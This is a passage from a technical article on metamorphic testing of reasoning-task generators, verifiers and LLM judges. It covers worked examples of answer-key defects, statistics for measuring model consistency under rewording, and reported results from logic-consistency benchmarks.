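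Another metamorphic relation detects this fault. Anna must have the same relationship to Clara as to David, since both are parents of Anna's husband. The faulty generator instead stores "mother-in-law" for Clara and "father-in-law" for David.

**`rectangle_count`** draws rectangles with keyboard characters and asks how many there are. The reference answer is the number of rectangles that the generator put in, and this may differ from the number that a reader can find in the finished picture. For example:

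```
  ###
  # #
#######
# # # #
#######
  # #
  ###
```

The generator can produce this picture by drawing one wide rectangle and one tall one that cross in the middle, or by drawing four small rectangles, one for each arm of the cross, that touch at their corners. Borders overlap in the same four cells either way, so the model would receive identical text even if the picture marks those cells. The reference answer, however, would be 2 for the first construction and 4 for the second. A reader who counted every rectangle with a complete outline would find 11.

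In this metamorphic test, two constructions of the same drawing must have the same reference answer. The test is unusual because the tester changes only the hidden data behind the instance, not its text. Random constructions will almost never produce the same drawing twice, so the tester has to build such pairs deliberately.

**`syllogism`** tasks are to determine whether a conclusion follows from two premises. The generator checks validity with traditional rules about distribution, where a statement distributes a term if it applies to every member of the class the term names. The generator correctly requires any term distributed in the conclusion to be distributed in its premise too. But it omits the rule, given in course notes from Texas A&M, that the middle term, which links the premises, must be distributed in at least one of them.

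Take this argument:

> All P are M. All S are M. So all S are P.

The argument "All P are M, and all S are M, so all S are P" is invalid. If P is cats, S is dogs and M is animals, the premises are true but the conclusion is that all dogs are cats. The middle term M isn't distributed in either premise, because "All P are M" describes every P but not every M, and "All S are M" describes every S but not every M. The generator still labels the argument valid, because the conclusion distributes only S, which the second premise also distributes.

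Renaming the terms or exchanging the premises doesn't expose the mistake. A more useful follow-up exchanges the negated conclusion with a negated premise. An argument is invalid exactly when both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the premises and $c$ is the conclusion, this means that $p_1$, $p_2$ and $\lnot c$ can all be true together. The argument from $p_1$ and $\lnot c$ to $\lnot p_2$ is invalid under exactly the same condition, so

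$$p_1, p_2 \models c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p_1, \lnot c \models \lnot p_2$$

The negation of "All S are P" is "Some S are not P", and the negation of "All S are M" is "Some S are not M". The follow-up is therefore:

> All P are M. Some S are not P. So some S are not M.

This conclusion distributes M because it implies that every M is distinct from certain S, but the first premise does not distribute M. The generator applies the rule it does have and labels the follow-up invalid. The two verdicts conflict, so one must be wrong.

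The follow-up doesn't catch just this example. As the table shows, negating a statement reverses which of its terms are distributed:

| Statement | Distributes | Negation | Distributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All S are P | S | Some S are not P | P |
| No S are P | S and P | Some S are P | neither |
| Some S are P | neither | No S are P | S and P |
| Some S are not P | P | All S are P | S |

If neither premise distributes M, the negation of the second premise does. The follow-up uses that negation as its conclusion and keeps the first premise, which doesn't distribute M. So whenever the generator misses an undistributed middle term, the follow-up breaks a rule that the generator does check, that a term distributed in the conclusion must be distributed in a premise. One follow-up per argument is enough to catch every case of this mistake.

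### Defects that survive every symmetry

**`futoshiki`**, from SynLogic, generates a puzzle in which each row and column contains every number once, and signs between neighbouring cells show which number is larger. The generator fills in a valid grid, then chooses each sign at random without looking at the numbers. Each sign has an even chance of being wrong. With the default four signs, the stored grid satisfies all of them with probability

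$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{16} = 6.25\%$$

so about fifteen in sixteen reference answers break the rules of their own puzzle.

Suppose a row of a 4×4 Futoshiki grid begins with 1 > 2. Reflecting the grid gives 2 < 1. Another symmetry replaces every number $d$ with $5-d$ and reverses every sign, which gives 4 < 3. All three statements are false. A symmetry preserves whether a grid is correct, so a test that compares the original grid's correctness with that of its transformed version won't detect the error.

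A direct check finds the defect by comparing each displayed sign with the two corresponding numbers in the stored grid. A test that reverses one sign and keeps the grid can also help, because the same grid can't be correct for both puzzles. A verifier that only compares replies with the stored grid gives that grid full marks in both cases, so it fails the test.

**`simple_geometry`** gives all but one of the interior angles of a convex polygon and asks for the missing one. The generator makes sure only that the missing angle is positive. If the given angles of a quadrilateral are 50°, 60° and 40°, the missing angle is 360° − 150° = 210°. But no interior angle of a convex polygon can exceed 180°, so the polygon in the question doesn't exist.

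The relations all hold here. Listing the angles in another order leaves the answer at 210°, and making one given angle 10° larger makes the missing one 10° smaller, as it should. The arithmetic is right, but the generator states a condition that it doesn't enforce. Again, checking the condition directly is enough to catch the fault. Triangles can't have this problem, because their angles add up to only 180°, so a tester who tried only triangles would miss it.

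The same reasoning covers several other defects in the audit. In this table, "exposed" means that a correct implementation would satisfy the relation and the faulty one would not:

| Generator | Defect | Relation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `time_intervals` | Ignores the displayed time in one date format | Ending an hour later adds an hour to the duration | Exposed |
| `operation` | Works out 2\*\*3\*\*2 from the left, giving 64 instead of 512 | Writing 2\*\*(3\*\*2) leaves the value unchanged | Exposed |
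| `object_properties` | Takes answers from properties that the text never mentions | Redrawing the hidden properties leaves the answer unchanged | Exposed |
| `star_placement_puzzle` | Stores a solution in which two stars touch, against the rules | Rotating the grid rotates the solution | Missed |
| `minesweeper` | Omits mines that follow only from combining several numbers | Revealing another safe cell never removes a mine from the answer | Missed |
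| `boolean_expressions` | Treats it as true that the Great Wall of China is visible from space | Reordering the parts of an "and" leaves the value unchanged | Missed |

The missed defects need different remedies. For the stars, the tester can apply the displayed rules to the stored solution. For the mines, the tester has to try every arrangement on a small board and keep the cells that contain a mine in all of them. Only someone who knows the fact can correct the claim about the Great Wall, as with the crab with eight legs.

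### Testing the text as well as the data

The `calendar_arithmetic` generator in Reasoning Gym includes questions about the number of business days between two dates. The interval can run into the following year, but the generator prints the starting year for both dates.

Ignoring public holidays, the interval from Monday 30 December 2024 to Friday 3 January 2025 contains five business days, counting both end dates. Moving both dates forward by a week does not change the count, so the interval from 6 to 10 January also contains five. If the test works on the generator's internal dates, it finds equal answers and passes.

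But the model reads a question about the period from 30 December 2024 to 3 January 2024, which ends almost a year before it begins. The reference answer is correct for the internal dates and wrong for the question. To see this, the test has to read the dates back from the text before it computes the answer:

```
assert solve(parse(render(x))) == stored
assert solve(parse(render(y))) == map_answer(stored)
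```

The first assertion now fails, while the second passes because both shifted dates lie in 2025. The first assertion was very unlikely to fail in the version that used only the internal data, but here it checks that the reference answer matches the question.

The tester should write `parse` to use only the text and to interpret it as a reader would. If the parser took the missing year from the stored data, or reused the renderer's assumption that both dates fall in the starting year, it could correct the mistake and hide it from the test.

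Reasoning Gym's `power_function` has the same kind of defect. For base −2 and exponent 2, it stores the answer 4 but prints the question as -2^2, which by convention means −(2²) = −4. Changing the base from −2 to 2 must leave an even power unchanged. A check of this relation passes on the internal data, where both powers are 4, but fails on the parsed questions, which give −4 and 4.

The transformation should still work on the structured data. Only the comparison should use the text, because the policy sees the text and its reward depends on how it answers.

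Sileo and colleagues include a few basic checks in every generator in their own collection. The checks confirm that the reference answer gets full marks, that the verifier doesn't accept unrelated answers indiscriminately, and that an empty or malformed reply doesn't crash it. These checks would probably have caught the verifier that accepted everything. But Sileo and colleagues note that they don't establish that the answers are correct. They also don't compare the text with the data behind it.

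### When a model is the verifier

Some tasks have answers in ordinary language, which a language model has to judge. MCP-Atlas, another benchmark in the audit by Zhang and colleagues, tests how well agents use external tools. A single model judges the replies to all 500 tasks by comparing each reply with a list of factual claims. The judge's instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%.

Zhang and colleagues gave this judge several inputs for which the correct verdict was known:

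| Input | What the judge should do | Tasks on which it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| The reference claims, word for word | Accept all of them | 25 |
| The same input twice, at temperature zero | Return the same verdict | 72 |
| A correct paraphrase of the reference | Accept it | 47 |
| Numbers 4% off | Accept them | 100 |
| Numbers 6% off | Reject them | 40 |

The second row tests the simplest metamorphic relation, in which the transformation does nothing. Ordinary programs almost always satisfy it. The judge violated it on 14% of the tasks, even at temperature zero, where a model always chooses the most probable next word.

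Some of the judge's 47 rejections of paraphrased answers are likely to be errors that would have occurred anyway. The judge failed to accept the reference claims on 25 tasks, and its verdicts changed on 72 tasks when the wording stayed the same. To measure the effect of the wording, a tester would have to score both versions several times and compare how often the judge accepts each.

The judge's inconsistency is a problem during training because identical replies may receive different rewards. An ordinary program can avoid part of this inconsistency. Once a number has been extracted from the reply, the program can check whether it is within 5% of the reference value and will return the same result every time.

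## Measuring a model's consistency

When the solver under test is a language model, one broken relation proves little, because the model may also change its answer when asked the same question twice. The judge model in the previous section did so on 14% of its tasks. The tester therefore has to measure how often each relation breaks over many instances, and work out how much of that rate comes from the transformation.

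### Four rates for pairs of answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 instances and one renamed version of each, and every instance has a single correct answer. The verifier's scores might be:

| | Follow-up right | Follow-up wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source right | 640 | 120 | 760 |
| Source wrong | 90 | 150 | 240 |
| Total | 730 | 270 | 1,000 |

For the 150 pairs with two wrong answers, the tester applies the answer map to the source answer and compares the result with the follow-up answer. Say they match in 100 pairs and differ in the other 50. Four rates then describe the model:

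| Rate | Definition | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent accuracy | Both answers are right | 640/1,000 = 64% |
| Violation rate | The answers break the relation | (120 + 90 + 50)/1,000 = 26% |
| Wrong-alike rate | Both are wrong and the relation holds | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| Loss rate | Correct source answers whose follow-up is wrong | 120/760 = 15.8% |

Consistent accuracy, the violation rate and the wrong-alike rate always add up to 100%, because each pair counts toward exactly one of them. A pair that breaks the relation is a violation. If a pair satisfies the relation, the follow-up answer is the image of the source answer, so both answers are right or both are wrong.

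This argument needs an exact relation and a single correct answer. If an instance has several correct answers, the tester compares the verifier's scores instead of the answers and counts a violation when exactly one reply is right. All pairs with two wrong replies then go into the third category. A reply with no readable answer counts as wrong, but the tester should record it separately, because two such replies match even if they share no reasoning.

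The violation rate can mislead on its own. One model tested by Zhou and colleagues had nearly the same violation rate under two prompts, 20.67% and 20.45%, but its consistent accuracy was 49.89% under the first and 69.78% under the second. The difference came from the wrong-alike rate, which fell from 29.44% to 9.77%.

The loss rate should be reported with its denominator, which here is the number of source instances the model solved. Zhou and colleagues report a "hidden defect rate" that divides the lost answers by all pairs, which would give 12% here instead of 15.8%. The gap is wider for weak models. A model that solves 20% of the source instances and loses half of them on the follow-up has a hidden defect rate of 10% and a loss rate of 50%.

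### What chance alone produces

Let *p* be the probability that a model solves a particular instance on one attempt. Two independent attempts at the same prompt disagree if the first is right and the second wrong, or the other way round. Each has probability $p(1-p)$, so

$$P(\text{one right, one wrong}) = 2p(1-p)$$

If a model solves an instance with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability that exactly one of two attempts is right is $2p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of 50% at *p* = 0.5. The probability that all *k* attempts are right is $p^k$. A model that solves every instance 90% of the time therefore has a consistent accuracy of only $0.9^4 \approx 65.6\%$ over four variants, even if all four are the same text. Consistent accuracy falls as the number of variants rises, so two figures are comparable only if they use the same number of variants.

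Instances usually differ in difficulty. Suppose that a model always solves half of the instances and solves each of the others with probability 0.5. Asking every question twice, without changing a word, gives:

- accuracy: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 75%
- pairs with one right and one wrong answer: ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.5 = 25%
- consistent accuracy: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.25 = 62.5%

A tester could report that this model "drops from 75% to 62.5% under renaming" even if renaming had no effect. The tester can't calculate the 62.5% from the overall accuracy, since 0.75² is 56.25%. The formula applies to each instance separately, and the tester rarely knows each instance's *p*.

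The solution is to repeat the unchanged prompt. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) includes an "identity" transformation that returns the original problem. The study has only 19 problems and scores replies by their similarity to a reference solution, which may not distinguish a correct number from a wrong one. The published stability rates also fit a total of 152 cases, or 19 problems times all eight transformations, so the unchanged prompt seems to be included in the rates it should help to interpret. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses the same idea to detect changes in a model's behaviour. Its "null test" compares two samples from one unchanged model, which should differ only by noise.

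The tester should repeat the follow-up prompt as well. Let *q* be the probability of solving the follow-up. A source answer and a follow-up answer then disagree in correctness with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Subtracting the average disagreement of the two repeated prompts leaves a simple result:

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

The excess is zero exactly when the transformation leaves the chance of success unchanged. Repeating only the source can hide a change. If the success rate is *p* = 0.5 on the source and *q* = 0.9 on the follow-up, source and follow-up disagree 50% of the time, but so do two attempts at the source, so the transformation seems harmless. Two attempts at the follow-up disagree only 18% of the time. The average of the two repeat rates is therefore 34%, and the excess is 16 percentage points, which equals (*q* − *p*)² = 0.4².

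Even a small excess matters because it equals the average squared change in an instance's chance of success. If answers to repeated prompts disagree on 20% of instances and answers to the two versions disagree on 21%, the excess is one percentage point. A ten-point change in every instance's chance of success, up or down, would produce that excess.

### Net change and flips

In the example with 1,000 pairs, 120 answers went from right to wrong and 90 from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by 3 points (30 answers), but 21% of the answers (210) flipped. The net change shows whether the renamed versions are harder overall. Comparing the flip rate with the rate for repeated prompts shows whether individual answers depend on the names. A transformation that makes half the instances harder and the other half easier can leave accuracy unchanged and still produce many more flips than repeating the prompts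 does.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks the net change. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, apply it to language models to find out whether making a model cheaper to run has made it less accurate. The test ignores pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong. If the two versions are equally hard, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like a fair coin. With *b* flips from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right, the test statistic is

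$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(120-90)^2}{210} = \frac{900}{210} \approx 4.29$$

Comparing this with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom gives a *p*-value of about 0.04. If renaming had no effect on accuracy, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in about 4% of experiments. Calculating the *p*-value directly from the coin-flip probabilities gives about 0.045. Kübler and colleagues look only for losses, so they use a one-sided test, which halves that figure. Renaming can also help a model, as it did in Aditi's study, so the two-sided test is safer here.

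An interval is more informative than the *p*-value. The variance of the net change over *n* pairs is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right] = \frac{0.21 - 0.0009}{1{,}000}$$

This gives a standard error of 1.45 points and a 95% interval for the loss from about 0.2 to 5.8 points. If the tester treated the 76% and 73% accuracies as coming from unrelated sets of questions, the interval would run from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 6.8. That interval includes zero, so the tester would miss the loss. Pairing helps because an instance that is hard in one version is usually hard in the other.

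Kübler and colleagues illustrate why flips and net change should be treated separately. They tested two compressed configurations of the same model on 25,282 questions. One flipped 8.71% of the scores with no loss of accuracy, while the other flipped 9.03% and lost a highly significant 0.79 points. They argue that flips have no natural reference level, because harmless software changes also cause some. In a metamorphic test, however, the flip rate on repeated prompts serves as that reference level.

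### Temperature zero doesn't solve the problem

Many testers set the temperature to zero to avoid chance violations. Zhou and colleagues did this wherever the service allowed it, and say that it eliminates randomness in the model's replies. They don't report repeating the unchanged prompts, so it's unclear how many of the violations they found would have occurred without any transformation.

Replies can still vary at temperature zero because computers round the results of additions, which means the order of the additions can affect the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server usually processes prompts in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this matters when two tokens have almost the same score. A difference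 in the last digit can then change which token the model picks, and all the text after that token may change too.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which one prompt ran alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical prompts, and in a mixed batch of 128. Only the reply in the batch of 8 differed from the others, starting at the 58th token. One prompt can't show how often this happens, but Kübler and colleagues found that 1.31% of right-or-wrong scores changed when they ran the same command twice at temperature zero. Switching to different software, another type of chip or a single chip changed between 2.4% and 2.8% of the scores. They also cite earlier work in which such differences changed the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 9%.

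In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Thinking Machines Lab attributes most of this variation to changes in server load, which change the batch size. Its engineers wrote replacement code that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the code produced 1,000 identical replies from one model but reduced tokens processed per second by about 61.5%. Testers who use a model through a commercial service can't install such code, but they can at least send source and follow-up prompts in random order, so that a busy hour or an unannounced model update doesn't affect only one type of prompt.

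Even if a model's outputs are perfectly repeatable, temperature zero can exaggerate small changes in its probabilities. Suppose a model answers a true-or-false question with a single token, and renaming lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.52 to 0.48. At temperature one, the success rate falls by four percentage points, but at temperature zero, the model goes from always right to always wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses similar examples to advise against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In one, success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 all become 0 or 1 at temperature zero, which triples the variance between questions.

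Repeating the unchanged prompt is also a weak check at temperature zero. The repeats will almost always agree, so nearly every violation looks like an effect of the renaming, even though an extra blank line might have changed the same answers. A tester who needs temperature zero, perhaps because the model's users will run it that way, can use the original prompt with a blank line added as a second baseline. Fixing the random seed at a higher temperature doesn't help much, because a different prompt changes the token probabilities, so the same random numbers can select different tokens.

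### Intervals for groups of variants

A tester often makes several follow-ups from each source instance. Five follow-ups from each of 200 instances give 1,000 answers, but these contain less information than answers to 1,000 separate instances, because a model that fails one follow-up of a hard puzzle will probably fail the others.

The earlier model, which always solves half the instances and solves the rest with probability 0.5, shows the size of the effect. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.37 points for its accuracy of 75%. The variance actually has two parts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Here the variance between instances is 0.0625 and the average variance within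 an instance is 0.125. If the variants of an instance are equally hard, the correct standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0625 + 0.125/5}{200}} \approx 2.09 \text{ points}$$

Extra variants reduce only the second term. With a thousand variants per instance, the standard error would still be about 1.77 points.

Real tests can show larger differences. Miller examined MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems in ten languages, which resembles a metamorphic test because translation should not change the answer. The standard error was 0.86 points when each translation counted as a separate question and 1.62 when the ten versions of each problem counted as a group. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as separate.

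A simple way to get correct intervals is to resample whole groups. Kaplan does this with questions that each have six paraphrases. In the following code, a group holds every answer to one instance and its variants, including the repeats:

```
function interval(groups, metric, rounds = 10000):
    values = []
    repeat rounds times:
        sample = draw len(groups) groups at random, with replacement
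        append metric(sample) to values
    sort values
    return the values 2.5% and 97.5% of the way through the list
```

The same function works for consistent accuracy, the violation rate, the loss rate and the excess over the repeated prompts. It also replaces McNemar's test when an instance has several follow-ups, because that test assumes independent pairs. Another option is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much the groups differ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that this model uses one figure for the variation between groups, so it is only approximate if some groups are much more uniform than others.

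### Testing several relations at once

A tester who tries 20 harmless transformations, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect one false alarm on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$. A single "significant" transformation, reported without the other 19, is therefore not good evidence that the model is inconsistent.

*evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for comparing models, offers two standard corrections and applies them to every comparison, including the ones a user might prefer to leave out. Both start by sorting the *p*-values from smallest to largest. Suppose five transformations, including the renaming with *p* = 0.038, give these results:

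| Rank | *p*-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.0100 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.0250 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Holm's method goes down the list and stops at the first *p*-value above its limit. It accepts only the first result here, since 0.014 is above 0.0125. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the last *p*-value within its limit and accepts every result up to that point, here the first four. Holm's method keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, while Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results at or below 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a tester looking for transformations to investigate further, and Holm's method is better for a claim that a particular transformation harms the model.

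Holm's guarantee holds even when the tests are related, as they are when all five transformations start from the same source answers. The usual Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee covers tests that are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence. Fisher's method, which Kübler and colleagues use to combine the results of several benchmarks into one *p*-value, requires independent tests, so it is suitable for results from separate generators but not for five transformations of the same instances.

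### Choosing the number of instances

Zhou and colleagues used at least 400 pairs for each category of transformation. They based this on the formula $1.96^2 \times 0.25 / 0.05^2$, which requires 385 pairs to estimate a single rate to within 5 points. A tester needs more pairs to detect a small loss of accuracy. Even with 1,000 pairs, if 21% of them flip, McNemar's test would detect a true loss of 3 points only about 54% of the time.

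Miller gives a formula for the number of instances. In the notation of this section, to detect a net change of δ with 80% probability at the 5% significance level, the tester needs

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_f^2}{K}\right)$$

Here *K* is the number of answers to each prompt, and $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ are the average values of $p(1-p)$ for the source and $q(1-q)$ for the follow-up. The remaining term, $\omega^2$, is the variance across instances of the change in the success probability, $p - q$. Suppose that $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ are both 0.10 and $\omega^2$ is 0.01. Repeated prompts then disagree 20% of the time and the two versions about 21% of the time, as before. For a loss of 3 points:

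| Answers per prompt | Instances needed | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,830 | about 3,660 |
| 2 | about 960 | about 3,840 |
| 5 | about 440 | about 4,400 |

Miller and Wang both recommend averaging several answers per question, and Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise when two models answer the same questions. This advice suits a benchmark with a fixed number of questions. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. A generator can produce new instances with almost no effort, so the number of answers matters more than the number of instances. Measuring the net change takes the fewest answers with one answer per prompt. Using two per prompt takes only about 5% more answers in total and also provides the repeated-prompt baseline.

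The tester has to estimate the variances from a pilot run with repeated answers. Miller recommends drawing complete groups for the pilot, so that it captures how similar the variants of an instance are. The pilot can also help the tester set the difficulty. Instances that the model always solves or never solves can't flip, so they use compute without helping McNemar's test. Kübler and colleagues removed the questions whose score never changed in ten trial runs from a test of 12,032 questions. This nearly halved the test and kept 86% to 89% of the flips in two comparisons. With a generator, the tester can choose settings at which the model solves some instances and fails others. The violation rate will then be higher than on an ordinary mix of instances, so the tester should publish the settings with it.

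## What consistency tests have found in models

Language models often change their answers when a problem is rewritten in a way that should not change the correct answer, but researchers disagree about why. A model may rely on familiar words more than on the logic. The rewritten version may be harder to read, as the monster puzzles were for people. The model may have changed its answer by chance, or the rewrite may have changed the correct answer.

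These explanations make different predictions. Chance turns right answers into wrong ones about as often as the reverse, even when the prompt stays the same. If the new version is harder to read, accuracy falls, but a model should recover some of the loss by reasoning for longer. A model that relies on familiar words should do worse when meaningless names replace familiar ones, even if the sentences stay simple.

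### Early results

Researchers noticed the problem several model generations ago. A 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues, which de Zarzà and colleagues cite as a forerunner, found that BERT and related models often gave contradictory answers when a factual question was reworded. In 2023, Shi and colleagues showed that adding irrelevant details to maths word problems made models much less accurate.

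Other researchers gave models planning problems in which random strings replaced all the meaningful names. Some early language models couldn't solve any of these problems, according to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026).

### Equivalent logical questions

For logic, Zhou and colleagues report the most detailed results, using entailment questions whose answers are True, False or Unknown. Ten of their 20 relations rewrite a formula as an equivalent one, two rename symbols, five rearrange the premises and three rewrite the conclusion. They applied these relations to three existing question collections, producing 76,298 pairs, and sampled 3,091 of them.

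In a later description of their software, Zhou and colleagues say that 2,673 of the sampled pairs come from one collection, FOLIO, so the results are mostly about questions of that kind. One relation didn't apply to any question, and four others had only 12 to 42 pairs each.

The default prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but gave no worked examples. It produced these results:

| Model | Source accuracy | Consistent accuracy | Violation rate | Wrong-alike rate |
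|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.53% | 60.97% | 20.84% | 18.19% |
| o4-mini | 69.36% | 56.20% | 22.06% | 21.74% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 69.91% | 55.65% | 24.72% | 19.64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.38% | 52.38% | 25.43% | 22.19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.34% | 56.84% | 26.76% | 16.40% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 72.44% | 56.71% | 29.44% | 13.85% |

DeepSeek Reasoner violated the relations most often but was the least likely to give the same wrong answer twice. Its consistent accuracy was slightly higher than that of o4-mini, which had far fewer violations.

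Adding worked examples to the prompt raised consistent accuracy for all six models but had less effect on violations. For o4-mini, consistent accuracy rose by 11 points to 67.55%, while the violation rate stayed at about 22%. Almost all of that improvement came from a drop in the wrong-alike rate, which halved. DeepSeek Chat's violation rate rose slightly, to 25.98%.

The type of change mattered more than the choice of model. On average, models broke 33.78% of the relations that rewrote conclusions, 33.06% of those that renamed symbols, 24.81% of those that rewrote formulas and 16.33% of those that rearranged premises. These are some of the individual relations:

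| Change | Average violation rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a premise in two | 13.92% | 6.0–18.5% |
| Reordering the premises | 14.83% | 8.5–21.0% |
| Merging two premises | 22.17% | 17.5–29.5% |
| Rewriting "if A, then B" as "not A, or B" | 26.50% | 25.0–28.5% |
| Renaming individual people or things | 32.08% | 28.5–35.5% |
| Renaming properties and relations | 34.03% | 25.0–38.5% |
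| Negating the conclusion twice | 33.42% | 28.0–47.5% |
| Adding "or" and a false statement to the conclusion | 37.50% | 23.5–53.0% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models approximate logical reasoning by matching patterns and depend heavily on particular words. The high rates for renaming seem to support this, but noise and faulty questions could also contribute to those rates.

### Noise and false alarms

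The study didn't repeat any prompts, so the gentlest relations have to serve as a rough substitute. Reordering the premises leaves every sentence unchanged, yet it produced violations in 14.83% of pairs. Repeating these prompts should produce no more disagreements than that on average, because the excess that a transformation adds, $(p-q)^2$, can't be negative. Noise of about 15% at most would leave much of the 33% for renaming unexplained. But renaming may also make the models less certain, which would make their answers to the renamed questions noisier. Only repeating the renamed prompts would show whether this happens.

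GPT-5.2 answered 510 source questions correctly but got the follow-ups wrong. It had 827 violations in all, so at most 317 answers went from wrong to right. Its accuracy therefore fell by at least 6 points, which is too much to be chance. Llama 3.3 went from right to wrong on 402 questions and from wrong to right on at most 384, so its losses and gains might be almost equal.

A net loss still doesn't show that a model relies on words, because the follow-up questions may be harder or faulty. Zhou and colleagues print one violation in full as a representative failure. The source question contains the premise that a text summarization model is trained with machine learning algorithms, some facts about three types of learning, and the conclusion that supervised learning is used to train the model. The tested language model correctly answered True. The follow-up replaces the properties and relations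 with symbols such as Pre1 and Pre5, where Pre5 stands for "is trained with". The language model then answered Unknown, which the researchers counted as an error.

The correct answer to the renamed question is Unknown. Three of its five premises constrain anything to which the summarization model bears relation Pre5, but none of the five implies that such a thing exists. All five can therefore be true when no such thing exists, and the conclusion is then false because it requires one. In the English original, "is trained with machine learning algorithms" implies that at least one algorithm exists. The formula stored with the question omits this information, and the renamed question reproduces the formula accurately. The English and the formula already differed before the renaming, so the violation is a false alarm.

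Zhou and colleagues sampled 360 of the 4,613 violations to estimate how common false alarms are. GPT-5.4 checked whether each follow-up text matched its formula and flagged 54 cases. People reviewed those cases and confirmed four mistranslations. The audit also found one reply that the software had misread, so the reported false-alarm rate was 5 in 360, or about 1.4%.

This figure is a minimum, because nobody checked the other 306 cases by hand. GPT-5.4 flagged many more errors than people confirmed, so it may have missed few, but its miss rate is unknown. Checking a random 60 of the 306 and finding no errors would have shown, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 5% were faulty.

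The audit would also miss some errors no matter how many texts it covered, because it compared each follow-up text only with the follow-up formula. In the summarization example, these agree. An audit that also compared the source text with the source formula could have found the error.

Some of the rewritten conclusions are questionable for a similar reason. For example, one relation adds "or five times five equals one" to the conclusion. If the premises rule out the original conclusion, so that the answer is False, a solver must know that five times five isn't one to answer False again, which isn't in the premises. Under the study's definition, an answer is False only if the premises rule the conclusion out, so a model that used only the premises could defend the answer Unknown.

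Renaming can also stop a model from using knowledge that would mislead it. In another of the study's examples, Tom lives in a neighbourhood of Seattle, and the conclusion is that he is a citizen of Washington. The reference answer is Unknown because no premise says that Seattle is in Washington. A model that draws on geography may wrongly answer True, then answer Unknown once invented names replace the places. The pair counts as a violation even though the follow-up answer is correct.

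Two other studies of logic avoid some of these problems. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) uses the same procedure to turn the original and rewritten formulas into English, so the two versions don't differ in who or what wrote them. Even advanced models lost substantial accuracy and contradicted themselves. The source of the text is therefore less likely to explain the whole effect in Zhou and colleagues' study, although an equivalent formula can still be longer or harder to follow.

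*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the types of rewriting more carefully, using 350 families of questions in seven categories. Most of the inconsistency came from adding negations, not from rephrasing. GPT-5.4, tested with reasoning on, had a separate weakness with quantifiers such as "all" and "some". These results fit the explanation that rewritten questions are harder to read better than the explanation that models depend on familiar words, because a double negation keeps the same nouns and verbs but gives the reader more to keep track of.

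Double negations can also be ambiguous. One example in the study asks, "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" The literal answer is "Yes". But people often use "Is it not the case that…?" to invite agreement with whatever follows, and a listener who hears it that way should answer "No".

### Several rewordings of the same problem

A model has more chances to contradict itself when a test includes more versions of each problem. *InvariantBench*, by Wasi, Khan and colleagues, tests 15 models on four equivalent forms of each of 1,200 problems, drawn from 16 tasks. The transformations lowered accuracy by only 1–5% for strong models and by more than 10 points for smaller ones. But full consistency across the forms was just over 48% for the best systems and below 5% for most models.

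A small loss of accuracy and a low rate of full consistency are compatible. Suppose a model solves 85% of the problems in one form and 83% in each of the other three. If its successes in the four forms are independent, it solves all four in

$$0.85 \times 0.83^3 \approx 48.6\%$$

of cases. Most of the shortfall doesn't come from the transformations. If the model attempted the first form four times, with independent results, it would be right every time in only $0.85^4 \approx 52.2\%$ of cases.

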